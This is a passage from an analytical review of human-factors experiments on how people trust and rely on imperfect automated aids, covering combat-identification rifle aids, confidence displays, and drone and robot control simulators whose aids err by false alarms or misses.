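Participants trusted the human expert most in all three tasks. In the two image-based tasks, trust fell after an error, and participants were no more forgiving of the human than of the machines. Rieger and his co-authors called the pattern an "imperfect automation schema".

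Rieger's results probably differ from Dzindolet's because participants had a different human in mind. Dzindolet's students compared the contrast detector with the previous participant, presumably another student, whereas Rieger's participants compared a machine with an expert. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) included both kinds of human in one simulated X-ray task. Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the human novice least. Trust fell after errors and recovered when the support was perfect again, and forgiveness did not differ among the three.

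The high initial expectations in the slide experiments may therefore show only that students thought a computer would outperform another student. The claim that people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's has less support, though it may still hold for some people. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research that separated high expectations of automation from the belief that automation works either perfectly or not at all. The two were weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust fell after an error.

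However, disuse doesn't depend on the schema. In the X-ray and chemical-plant experiments, Rieger's participants estimated their aid's reliability at about 77% and 75% on average, although it had been right at least 90% of the time. People who underestimate an aid by that much may neglect it even if they would judge a human just as harshly.

### Aids with an expert's label

Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), tested whether people follow a machine more readily when it is called an expert, since people may trust an expert more than a novice. In the study, 41 students searched simulated radar images for an enemy target. Each image stayed on the screen for one second. On some trials, a message then gave the aid's confidence that a target was present, as 75%, 50% or 25%. On the others, there was no aid. Students learned after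 each decision whether they had been right.

One group worked with the "Super Contrast Detector", which the experimenters described as highly advanced, with superior test scores. The other group worked with the "Contrast Detector", which they described as obsolete and inferior. Both aids gave the same quality of information. With either aid, a target was present in 75% of the images rated at 75% confidence, 50% of those rated at 50%, and so on.

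The label had no significant effect when the images were clear. When they were poor, it changed what students reported:

| Aid's confidence | Targets in 24 poor images | Reported with "expert" aid | Reported with "novice" aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 12 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| 25% | 6 | 9.0 | 10.1 |

The 50% row is the clearest evidence of automation bias in these detection experiments. A target was equally likely to be present or absent, so the message gave no reason to favor either answer, yet students with the "expert" aid reported about three more targets and raised more false alarms than students with the "novice" one. The 75% row is harder to interpret. The difference was only borderline significant, and if three in four images contain a target, someone who has seen almost nothing should report one every time.

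The students had some excuse, since the experimenters had told them that the expert system performed better, but feedback throughout could have shown them that its 50% meant no more than the other aid's. Spain (2009) ran a larger version with 115 participants for his doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*. Confidence and expertise again affected trust and compliance, particularly when image quality was poor, and participants again raised more false alarms with the expert system. An impressive description of a targeting aid may therefore influence operators most in smoke, darkness or clutter, when they are least able to check the aid.

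### One error by a robot

A more recent Army experiment examined whether trust recovers when a machine explains its actions. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes how Julia Wright and colleagues had participants watch a simulated infantry squad cross a training course with a small robot. The soldiers always responded correctly to events along the way, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted the situation and did the wrong thing. It always displayed the reasons for its actions and their expected outcome, and in some trials also the underlying logic of its decisions.

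Participants who saw an error rated the robot as less reliable from then on, even if it made no more errors, and the extra information about its logic did not prevent this. Their ratings improved slowly as the robot continued without error. For the rest of the trials, they were less confident in their own ratings than participants who had never seen an error. Showing the robot's logic raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

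These results give less reason for pessimism about explanations than they seem to. The students in the 2003 slide studies learned why an aid might err, which accounts for a mistake, whereas Wright's participants saw the reasoning that had led the robot to make one. A lower rating may also be fair. An observer who has seen one error in 20 decisions should put the robot's reliability at around 95%, and after 20 more correct decisions at around 97.5%. The evidence therefore justifies a rating that falls at once and recovers slowly, which becomes disuse only if people then reject help that would improve their results. Wright's participants only watched and rated the robot, so the experiment could not show whether they would have rejected such help.

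The Fort Sill experiments do not appear to have been replicated in 2025 or 2026, but recent work with robots has found a similar fall in trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked with a robot on construction-style tasks. When the robot delivered objects, trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success, then fell to 57.0 after a scripted failure. When it gathered information, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1. The robot then apologized, but this restored trust less effectively in the information task, which is closer to what a targeting aid does.

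## Rifle simulators and displays of reliability or confidence

The students in Dzindolet's 2001 slide experiment knew how often their aid was right, but they did not depend more on the better aids. In a Canadian research project with a rifle-mounted aid, however, people weighted the aid's output more appropriately when researchers told them how reliable it was. Other researchers have shown people an aid's confidence in each piece of advice, with mixed results.

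### What "unknown" means

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the Canadian project's closing report, describes how such an aid works. An interrogator on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query. If the target has a working transponder on the helmet, the transponder decodes the query and replies, and the aid identifies a friend. If there is no reply, the aid can report only "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

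"Friend" is easy to act on if no enemy has obtained a transponder, but "unknown" is ambiguous, and its meaning depends partly on how many friends fail to reply. Suppose a soldier meets 100 friends and 100 enemies, and 25 of the friends fail to reply. The aid reports "unknown" for 125 figures, of whom 80% are enemies. This multiplies the odds of an enemy by 4, so by the criterion formula a soldier with a d′ of 1.5 should lower the criterion by 0.92. If 50 friends failed to reply, only 67% of the "unknown" figures would be enemies, and the soldier should lower the criterion by only 0.46.

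With 25 failures to reply, the soldier's errors would depend on how he or she treated "unknown":

| Use of the aid | Friends shot | Enemies missed |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 23 | 23 |
| Hold fire on "friend", judge "unknown" figures by eye | 6 | 23 |
| Hold fire on "friend", make the best shift after "unknown" | 14 | 5 |
| Hold fire on "friend", shoot every "unknown" figure | 25 | 0 |

A soldier who reads "unknown" as "hostile" would shoot more friends than a soldier with no aid. The best shift gives the fewest total errors, but a soldier using it would shoot more than twice as many friends as one who judges the "unknown" figures by eye, because the calculation treats shooting a friend and missing an enemy as equally bad. If shooting a friend were four times as bad, that would exactly offset the evidence from "unknown", and the soldier should judge those figures by eye.

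Civilians make "unknown" even weaker evidence that someone is hostile. Suppose the same soldier is in a village with 20 enemies, 20 friends and 60 civilians without transponders. If a quarter of the friends fail to reply, the aid reports "unknown" for 85 people, and only 24% of them are enemies. The device works as well as before, but an "unknown" now barely raises the chance that someone is an enemy above the 20% for the village as a whole.

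### What people can tell by eye

The weight soldiers should give to "unknown" also depends on how well they can identify a target without the aid. The Canadian project, which ran in this form from 2006 to 2009 under Bryant at Defence R&D Canada, had a simulator for measuring this, called IMMERSIVE. It was a modified version of the video game *Unreal Tournament* in which the participant played an infantry soldier. It ran on ordinary computers and let the experimenters control precisely what participants saw, but Bryant acknowledges that it lacked realism.

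Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, used it to study how people identify friends and enemies who don't always look as expected. Their 30 participants were employees of the agency, students and people from local universities. Each guarded a fixed position while computer-controlled soldiers moved through the scene one at a time, ten friends and ten enemies in each of ten blocks. Soldiers on the two sides differed in uniform, rifle, direction of movement, and whether they paused along the way. In eight of the blocks, two of the friends or two of the enemies had one feature of the other side, such as a friend carrying an AK-47 or an enemy wearing Canadian camouflage.

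In every block, participants shot more than 80% of the enemies on average. They also shot 15% to 25% of the friends, even in the blocks where every figure had the standard features. These rates imply a d′ of at least about 1.5, so the imaginary soldier in the table is not unusually poor at the task.

The misleading features had little effect. Neither d′ nor the share of friends shot changed significantly from block to block. Response bias changed slightly, but Bryant and Smith appear to have interpreted it backwards. They describe a positive c as a tendency to call a target an enemy, whereas under their formula it means reluctance to do so. By that formula, their results suggest that participants became slightly more reluctant to shoot in most of the blocks where some enemies resembled friends. They became slightly more willing in most of those where some friends resembled enemies, which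 is the more dangerous change.

The hit rates support this reading. Participants shot fewer enemies when some enemies had a friend's uniform or rifle than in the closing block, where all features were standard. But the evidence is weak, because response bias in these blocks did not differ significantly from that in the opening block, and everyone completed the blocks in the same order. Four months before the full report came out, Bryant wrote that uncertainty about friends' features led participants to shoot more friends, but the full analysis does not support this.

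Expectations may matter more than appearance. In another of the project's experiments, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village, sometimes after reading a warning of a general threat. The warning made them more likely to report hostile contacts. According to Bryant, it did not significantly improve their detection of real enemies, and it marginally increased the share of friendly and neutral figures they misidentified. A soldier using a rifle aid would also have such expectations whenever the aid responded "unknown".

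### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) compared people who knew how reliable their identification aid was with people who had to judge this for themselves. They found that earlier studies had not defined reliance clearly, so they measured it by comparing each participant's response bias with the best bias for someone with that aid, given how common enemies were and what each outcome was worth.

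According to Bryant's summary, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, but telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. This makes sense because, to learn that "unknown" means an enemy 67% of the time rather than 80%, a soldier would have to keep track of how many "unknown" figures turned out to be friends while deciding whether to shoot the next one.

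The result seems to conflict with Dzindolet's, but the two experiments used different standards. Dzindolet looked at error rates on slides where the aid was right or wrong, while Wang and her colleagues compared behavior with a calculated optimum. The decision task also differed. Dzindolet's students received a definite answer, "present" or "absent", about a slide they could no longer see. A soldier using a rifle aid is still looking at the target the aid has failed to identify, and the reliability figure helps the soldier interpret that failure.

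More appropriate reliance does not necessarily reduce friendly-fire deaths. Suppose a soldier had been ignoring "unknown" and then learned that it meant an enemy 80% of the time. If he followed the standard that counts shooting a friend and missing an enemy as equally bad, he would start shooting more readily. In the example, friends shot would rise from 6 to 14 and enemies missed would fall from 23 to 5. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the experimenters value each outcome, and a commander might value them differently.

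The experiment may also help explain why people's beliefs about an aid predict their behavior so poorly. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief and reliance were only weakly related. Bryant takes this to suggest that belief affects reliance through trust. The weak relationship is consistent with that explanation. If belief affected reliance only through trust, and trust had a correlation of 0.5 with each, belief and reliance would have a correlation of only 0.25. However, correlations can't establish which factor influenced which, and using the aid may itself have changed how much people trusted it.

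In a second experiment, the Toronto group varied how users activate the aid and the form of its feedback, because simulated aids differ from real prototypes in both respects. The changes affected how much people trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. Bryant suggests that the difference in trust could still influence how people use the system, but the experiment provides little support for this.

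At least one experiment has tested an aid of this type with real weapons. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) had 12 US military police soldiers complete live-fire scenarios with M16A2 rifles. The rifles carried an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time, and the soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. As expected, both the goggles and the aid's reliability had a significant effect. The soldiers therefore cannot have ignored the aid completely, even under time pressure with live ammunition, but this does not establish whether they gave it the right weight.

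### Building reliability into the display

A reliability figure given to soldiers before a mission may be out of date by the time they need it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) therefore tested displays that changed with the aid's reliability. One used a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. The other showed reliability as a continuous proportion. They also varied whether the reliability information was part of the identification signal or separate from it.

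Bryant reports that sensitivity was higher with the degrading graphic, while people relied on the aid more appropriately when the identification and its reliability were shown together. With separate displays, a soldier has to look in two places and combine what they show, and under pressure may read only the identification. When the identification signal itself fades, the soldier can't read it without also seeing how far to trust it.

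Sensitivity here measures how well the soldier and the aid together separate friends from enemies, so it could have improved without people seeing the targets any better. If some "unknown" signals are stronger evidence than others, a soldier who weights each accordingly will separate friends from enemies better than one who treats them all alike. A fading graphic may have made those differences easier to judge.

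The interrogator can't supply the number for a display like this by itself, because the probability that an "unknown" target is hostile depends on how many friends, enemies and civilians are nearby. *Blue-force tracking*, which collects the positions of friendly units and puts them on a shared map, could provide part of this information, but only if the positions are current.

The project included no field experiments. Bryant had planned an evaluation during a military exercise, but organizers were reluctant to change their training plans to allow a controlled comparison. He considered Bold Quest Plus, a July 2008 exercise in Florida, but it did not allow direct measurement of the relevant decisions. The forward air controllers, who make some of the most important identifications, were helping to run the exercise and so produced no data.

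### From average reliability to confidence in each case

An operator who knows an aid's average reliability can judge how much to depend on it overall, but not which pieces of advice to doubt. A confidence display is meant to help with this by showing how likely each piece of advice is to be right. If it works, the operator can accept good advice and reject bad advice more often, instead of becoming more or less willing to accept all of it.

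Much of the hope for such displays comes from an experiment with pilots that McGuirl and Sarter published in 2006. An automated aid advised the pilots as they made decisions about ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Some pilots learned only how reliable the aid was overall, while others had a graph, updated for each case, that showed whether the aid's confidence was high, variable or low. The pilots with the graph were less prone to automation bias, but many of them reported simply rejecting low-confidence advice, including advice that was correct.

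*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), from a group at the University of Western Australia, reports a less encouraging result. Participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, given the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, the importance of each factor, and conditions such as rain along the route. An aid called the Recommender recommended one vehicle as Plan A. It was right 75% of the time, and when it was wrong it had overlooked or miscalculated the effect of some condition. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and then learned whether they and the Recommender had been right.

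The 131 participants were undergraduates, and each completed 200 missions for course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars. For 67 of them, the Recommender's advice on each mission also came with a confidence level, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the two levels appeared equally often. These participants learned in training that the levels meant 90% and 60%, respectively, and the advice was correct at approximately those rates.

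Participants used this information. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of both its wrong and its correct advice. They took longer to reach correct decisions and found the work harder. Overall, though, they were no more accurate, no faster, and no more trusting of the aid than the 64 participants who saw no confidence information. Showing participants how the Recommender had reached its advice did make them more accurate.

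All the information participants needed to find the better vehicle was on the screen, so a warning of low confidence could have prompted them to use the extra time to check the Recommender's advice for mistakes. If they had, they should have been better at telling right advice from wrong on low-confidence missions. Their d′ did not differ significantly between the two confidence levels, which suggests that low confidence mostly made them more suspicious of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

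The same group then tested a more direct instruction to check in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), which used a similar vehicle-management task. When participants' trust in the aid was inappropriate, some received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make them more accurate. Skitka's "Verify" prompts had failed in much the same way in the flight-monitoring task.

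### When a confidence display can help

The two aids' accuracy at low confidence could explain much of the disagreement between the two confidence experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that McGuirl and Sarter's aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Because there were only two possible answers, low confidence was a good reason to do the opposite of what the aid advised. In the Australian experiment, even low-confidence advice was right more often than not, so a participant with no other information should have accepted all of the aid's advice.

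A confidence display can improve accuracy only by changing decisions. Someone who knows that an aid is right 75% of the time should overrule it when their own evidence favors the other answer by more than 3 to 1. This threshold should rise to 9 to 1 when the aid displays 90% confidence and fall to 1.5 to 1 when it displays 60%. The person should accept the advice at either confidence level if their evidence against it is weaker than 1.5 to 1, and reject it at either level if that evidence is stronger than 9 to 1, so the display should affect only decisions where the evidence lies between these limits.

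It is possible to estimate how much difference this makes to an ideal user. Suppose that the user has a d′ of 1.5, that his or her errors are independent of the aid's, and that high and low confidence are equally common. (This was true of the Australian experiment and is only an assumption for the icing aid.)

| Aid's accuracy at high / low confidence | User knows only the average | User knows the confidence in each case | Gain |
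|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60%, as in the Australian experiment | 82.5% correct | 84.7% correct | 2.2 points |
| 89% / 25%, as in the icing experiment | 77.7% correct | 86.5% correct | 8.7 points |

Even a perfect user would gain only about two correct decisions in a hundred from the Australian display, unless it also prompted better checking. An experiment comparing groups of 67 and 64 students could easily miss a gain that small. The finding that confidence information did not help is therefore weaker evidence against confidence displays in general than it appears, though it is good evidence that a display with these two levels has little value.

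The icing result is also less encouraging than it looks, because few designers would let an aid give advice that is wrong three times in four. They could reverse the advice, or withhold it when the aid's confidence is low. Either change would provide much of the benefit without requiring the operator to interpret a graph.

Other experiments have also had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley gave people judging colored dots an estimate of how strong the aid's evidence was, as a numerical rating in one study and as a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1 in another. None of these formats improved their use of the aid. But Wiczorek and Manzey found in 2014 that people did better with alarms that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high" than with single-level alarms. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests a reason. In the experiments where graded information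 helped, people also had a second task to do by hand, so they may have had less time to check the aid and more use for a signal of when to check it. If so, confidence displays may help busy operators more than the single-task experiments indicate, though nobody in the Australian experiment had a second task.

The display also has to give operators information that they can't already get from the view. Suppose the operator who is right on 90% of clear views and 50% of obscured ones has an aid that is right 80% of the time on average, 95% when its confidence is high and 65% when it is low. If its confidence is high on clear views and low on obscured ones, an experienced operator can predict it from the view, and the display adds nothing. If the aid uses a different sensor, so that its confidence is unrelated to the view, the display helps. The operator should then follow the aid on clear views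 when its confidence is high, instead of always relying on his or her own judgment for those views. But this changes the decision for only a quarter of the contacts, and overall accuracy rises from 85% to just over 86%.

The stated confidence is accurate in all these examples, as it was in the Australian experiment, where the researchers ensured it was. A rifle aid's stated confidence would not be guaranteed to be accurate. If its designers calibrated the display on equal numbers of friends and enemies, it might correctly show an 80% chance that an "unknown" figure was hostile. In the village with 60 civilians, it would still show 80%, although the true figure was 24%. The soldiers who used the display as intended would then be the most likely to shoot the wrong person.

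## Robot and drone control simulators with two kinds of faulty cueing

Someone controlling a drone or a robot usually has to steer, study a camera image and answer messages, whereas a soldier with a rifle aid judges one figure at a time. The drone or robot operator may also depend on an alarm to know when to look elsewhere. In simulators of this work, participants handle two or three tasks at once while an aid helps with one of them. The experimenters vary whether the aid's errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses, and measure the effect on the aided task and the other tasks.

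### How the threshold trades misses for false alarms

An alerting aid calculates a score from its sensors and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, but does not change how well the aid tells targets from non-targets. For example, if 50 of 1,000 contacts were hostile, the drilling aid with the lowest threshold in the experiment by Zuniga and colleagues would flag about 12 more hostile contacts than the one with the highest threshold, and would give 114 more false alerts.

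Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) write in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that designers generally choose a low threshold for alerts. If Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance is right, this choice determines the kind of harm. False alarms should reduce compliance, so operators respond to alerts late or not at all. Misses should reduce reliance, so operators keep checking the raw data while the aid is silent, and their other tasks suffer.

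### Drone pilots with a faulty alarm

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tested this at the University of Illinois. In the 2005 experiment, 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone through nine mission legs, with three tasks:

- They flew to a set of coordinates, circled the target there, and used a camera to answer a question such as which weapons were on the south side of a building.
- Along the way, they looked for small camouflaged targets.
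- They also watched gauges for system failures, of which there were ten.

The aid sounded an alarm for system failures, so it distracted pilots from the search for targets rather than helping with it. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The false-alarm-prone aid made three false alarms and one miss, and the miss-prone aid made three misses and one false alarm. Wickens and his co-authors describe both as 60% reliable. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect but not how often it would occur. In the table, a pilot is "busy" when inspecting a target with the camera.

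| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a failure, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time before first look at the gauges, busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges, not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged targets found, not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

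The results mostly fit Meyer's distinction. After an alert, pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as promptly as pilots with the perfect one. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look, and then about seven more to confirm that the failure was real. While the alarm was silent, however, the miss-prone aid drew attention away from the search. Pilots using it spent more time on the gauges than pilots with no aid and found the fewest camouflaged targets, although the differences in targets found were only marginally significant.

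Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid unexpectedly looked at the gauges about as much as pilots with no aid, even though the aid missed only one failure in ten and its silence was nearly always trustworthy. Wickens and colleagues suggest that false alarms had made the pilots suspicious of the whole system. Each group had only about ten pilots, so this result is only tentative. The figures for the unaided pilots also need some caution, since their average first look at the gauges came later than their average response.

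Dixon and Wickens reported two similar experiments, without eye tracking, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). Misses affected only reliance, while false alarms seemed to affect both compliance and reliance. But the measures of the pilots' other tasks were too insensitive to establish this.

### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. They replaced the drone with a joystick task that gave a continuous measure of attention. Thirty-two students kept a drifting symbol on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Students had to combine two scales and compare the result with limits that changed every 30 seconds to tell whether the gauge had left its safe range.

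A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 failures but also gave false alerts in 32 of the other 40 trials. The miss-prone aid announced only 8 of the failures and never gave a false alert. Both aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials (60%). The students knew which kind of error their aid made.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
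|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alert | no alerts | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Aid's errors that students accepted | no aid | none | 35% | 5% |

Students responded to the miss-prone aid's rare alerts as fast as to a perfect aid's, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms made responses to correct alerts about four times slower. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were also worse at detecting failures than those with no aid, while the miss-prone group was not significantly worse.

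To test reliance, the researchers compared tracking error on the joystick task in the seconds before any alert or failure. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students using it had no reason to check the gauge while it was silent and should have tracked as well as those with the perfect aid. But their error was 243, roughly double that of the groups with a perfect aid or none. (The report's text gives 131 and 98 for these groups, but appears to have swapped them.) The miss-prone group's error was 182, which was not significantly different from the false-alarm group's. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm both compliance and reliance, while misses harm only reliance.

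Students may have tracked poorly because they were reading the limits in advance to prepare for the next alert, rather than because they distrusted the aid's silence. The false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert in nine trials out of ten, and each one required some mental arithmetic, so reading the limits early would leave less to do when the alert came. Dixon and his co-authors considered this explanation and objected that these students responded more slowly, not more quickly. But the students might have been slower still without a preview. The researchers also suggest that the frequent sounds may have been distracting in themselves, or that false alarms may damage trust in the whole aid because people notice them immediately, while a miss can go unnoticed.

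The students agreed with 35% of the false alerts, which Dixon and colleagues count as low compliance but which seems too high for this aid. The aid gave an alert for every failure and for 80% of the trials without one, so an alert multiplied the odds of a failure by only 1.25. By the criterion formula, a student with the unaided group's d′ should have accepted only about 7% of the false alerts if both kinds of error were equally bad. The students seem to have accepted about five times that many while also responding more slowly, so a slow response to an alarm does not prove that the operator is giving it less weight.

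With the miss-prone aid, students caught 95% of the failures that the aid failed to announce. In Skitka's flight-monitoring experiment, students with an aid caught only 59% of such events. The two tasks differ in many ways, but one obvious reason for the gap is that Skitka's aid announced 94% of events and Dixon's miss-prone aid only 20%. When an aid misses four failures in five, people have to watch the gauge themselves. Experiments with such poor aids help separate compliance from reliance, but they probably understate how often people overlook the failures that a good aid misses. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, calls even error rates of about 30% in previous experiments unrealistically high.

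### Tank gunners with a robot to control

The aids in these Illinois experiments monitored gauges. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, by Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), the aid instead detected military targets alongside the drone operator. Dixon and colleagues cite a 2005 report by the same three researchers, in which false alarms from a target-search aid disrupted the operator's other task at least as much as misses did.

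Modeling of a future tank crew had suggested that the gunner had the most capacity to control a robot as well, but might neglect protecting the tank. In *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory describe two experiments on whether target cueing, which showed the gunner where to look, could prevent this neglect.

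In the experiment with a perfect aid, 20 students rode in a simulated tank along a route lasting about 15 minutes. They had to fire at ten armed soldiers and report ten unarmed civilians. Meanwhile, they searched for enemy soldiers with a robot, which they either steered or supervised, and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds. The aid was a belt with eight vibrating units that indicated the direction of a hostile soldier. In some conditions, it also included an icon on the screen. The aid never cued civilians.

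With the aid, the students detected more hostile soldiers, answered more questions correctly, found more targets when steering the robot, and rated their workload lower. But the share of civilians they detected fell from 45% to 28%. The students looked around less because the belt signaled when to look, so they missed civilians they would have seen while scanning for soldiers. These were omission errors, even though the aid worked as intended.

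Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had found a similar effect in 1999 with see-through helmet displays. Participants searched for targets hidden in terrain while monitoring information on the display. Cues helped them find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from more important, unexpected targets that the display did not cue. The researchers call this *cognitive tunneling*. The effect was smaller with a hand-held display, which didn't lay its symbols over the scene.

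These experiments provide some of the most direct measurements of omission errors in target search, because the researchers could compare cued and uncued searches. They don't all establish bias, since a gunner who misses some civilians but finds more armed soldiers may be making a reasonable trade-off, depending on how serious each omission is. In the helmet-display experiments, however, participants neglected the most important targets, so their use of the cues is much harder to defend.

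Chen and her colleagues recruited 24 students for their experiment with faulty aids and told them that the cueing was unreliable. The false-alarm-prone aid cued all ten hostile soldiers and gave eight false alerts. The miss-prone aid cued two of the ten and gave no false alerts. Both aids were again 60% reliable.

In this experiment, misses seemed to do more harm than false alarms. The number of hostile soldiers detected did not differ significantly between the two aids in the experiment's own data. But when the researchers added comparable data from the experiment with the perfect aid, students with the false-alarm-prone aid did significantly better than those with the miss-prone one. Students steering the robot by hand also found more targets with the robot if their gunnery aid was false-alarm-prone. These averages combine opposite patterns from students who reported good control of their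 attention and students who reported poor control.

Only 12 students used each aid, so the evidence is weak, but the difference from the gauge experiments makes sense. A gunner could check an alert by turning the sight and looking, and the false-alarm-prone aid gave the direction of every hostile soldier. With the miss-prone aid, the gunner had to find eight of the ten soldiers unaided while driving a robot somewhere else. In Dixon's experiment, checking an alert took mental arithmetic, and a false alert didn't help participants find anything.

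Chen and her colleague Michael Barnes extended the work in 2012 to operators managing a team of ground robots. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended changes to the robots' routes. When RoboLeader was perfectly reliable, it shortened missions. In a second experiment, it was 60% or 90% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. The kind of error affected performance on tasks that required visual scanning, including target detection and route editing.

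An operator's trust in one robot may also depend on the errors of another. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, simulated ground robots searching an office building for people and bombs. Participants adjusted their trust to each aid's reliability, but when they worked with a good aid and a poor one together, the reliability of each also influenced how they judged and used the other. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error, which is the opposite of what Dzindolet's perfect automation schema predicts.

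### Whether a poor aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon pooled the results of earlier experiments to estimate how reliable a diagnostic aid has to be before it helps. They found that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. The estimate has been influential, and the 2025 paper *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still gives a threshold of 70% to 75%.

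An ideal user would never do worse with an aid than without one, because they could ignore it. People who do worse must be giving the aid the wrong weight or losing time and attention to it. Both depend on the task, so there is no reason to expect the threshold to be the same for every task.

Whether the two 60% reliable aids helped the student pilots depended on how busy the pilots were. When they weren't busy, pilots with either aid detected every failure and responded in about three seconds, compared with about seven for unaided pilots. When they were busy with the camera, they detected 42% of failures with one aid and 58% with the other, compared with 92% for unaided pilots.

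Reliability is also a poor measure of how much an aid can help. If one contact in twenty is hostile, an aid that never raises an alert is 95% reliable, well above the threshold, but useless because it misses every hostile contact.

Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, tested whether the 70% reliability figure holds for finding and identifying military vehicles. He found very little consistency. The reliability an aid needed to be useful depended on whether its errors were misses or false alarms, how far away the vehicles were, whether the person had to find a vehicle or identify it, and which outcome he measured.

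Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment for a US Army laboratory, reported in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in still pictures of grassland, with no time limit. After searching nine pictures without help, participants used six versions of an aid that placed tank icons over the scene, ranging from 25% to 100% reliable. The aid's errors were tanks without icons in half of the design and houses with icons in the other half.

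The miss-prone aid never made participants miss more tanks than they missed without an aid, even when it was 25% reliable. They compensated by searching longer, and reported that this used more of their mental resources. Monfort and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Ewart de Visser and Raja Parasuraman in which even an aid that missed up to 70% of targets improved performance. They reason that every target an aid marks is one fewer for the person to find, and that the aid doesn't make unmarked tanks harder to see.

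Even when the false-alarm-prone aid made relatively few errors, participants missed more tanks than they had without it, although every tank had an icon. They also clicked on more houses, particularly distant ones, and spent less time on each picture as the aid got worse. Overall, they were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as participants with the miss-prone aid. Monfort and his co-authors suspect that the clutter of icons made people give up. Trust ratings were similar for the two aids, so participants apparently did not realize how differently the aids affected them.

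For this task, 70% is therefore too high a threshold for a miss-prone aid and too low for a false-alarm-prone one. But the two aids are hard to compare directly because the number of tanks differed. At each level of reliability, tanks and marked houses totaled 36. With the miss-prone aid, all 36 were tanks, and the 25% reliable version marked nine of them. With the false-alarm-prone aid at 25% reliability, only nine were tanks and 27 were houses. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so some of the harm may have come from the scarcity of tanks rather than the false icons.

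The experiment was also a lenient test of misses for two other reasons. Participants had no second task, so unlike Chen's gunners they had time to search longer. They also always saw the unaided pictures first, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from the aid. Monfort's reliability figures are not exactly comparable to those in the drone experiments, because they leave out the trees and houses that the aid correctly left unmarked.

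### When each kind of error does more harm

One explanation Dixon and colleagues offered was that false alarms do more damage because people notice them more. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when both kinds of error are equally noticeable. Sixty-eight participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was either false-alarm-prone or miss-prone. Trust fell by a similar amount with both. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's distinction predicts.

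This result makes it more plausible that noticeability explains part of the extra harm from false alarms. It does not show that false alarms leave reliance unchanged, because reliance could have fallen with both aids and fallen further with the miss-prone one. Dixon's students showed the same pattern in their answers, accepting 92% of correct silences from the false-alarm-prone aid and 82% from the miss-prone one. The sign that false alarms had also reduced their reliance came from the joystick task.

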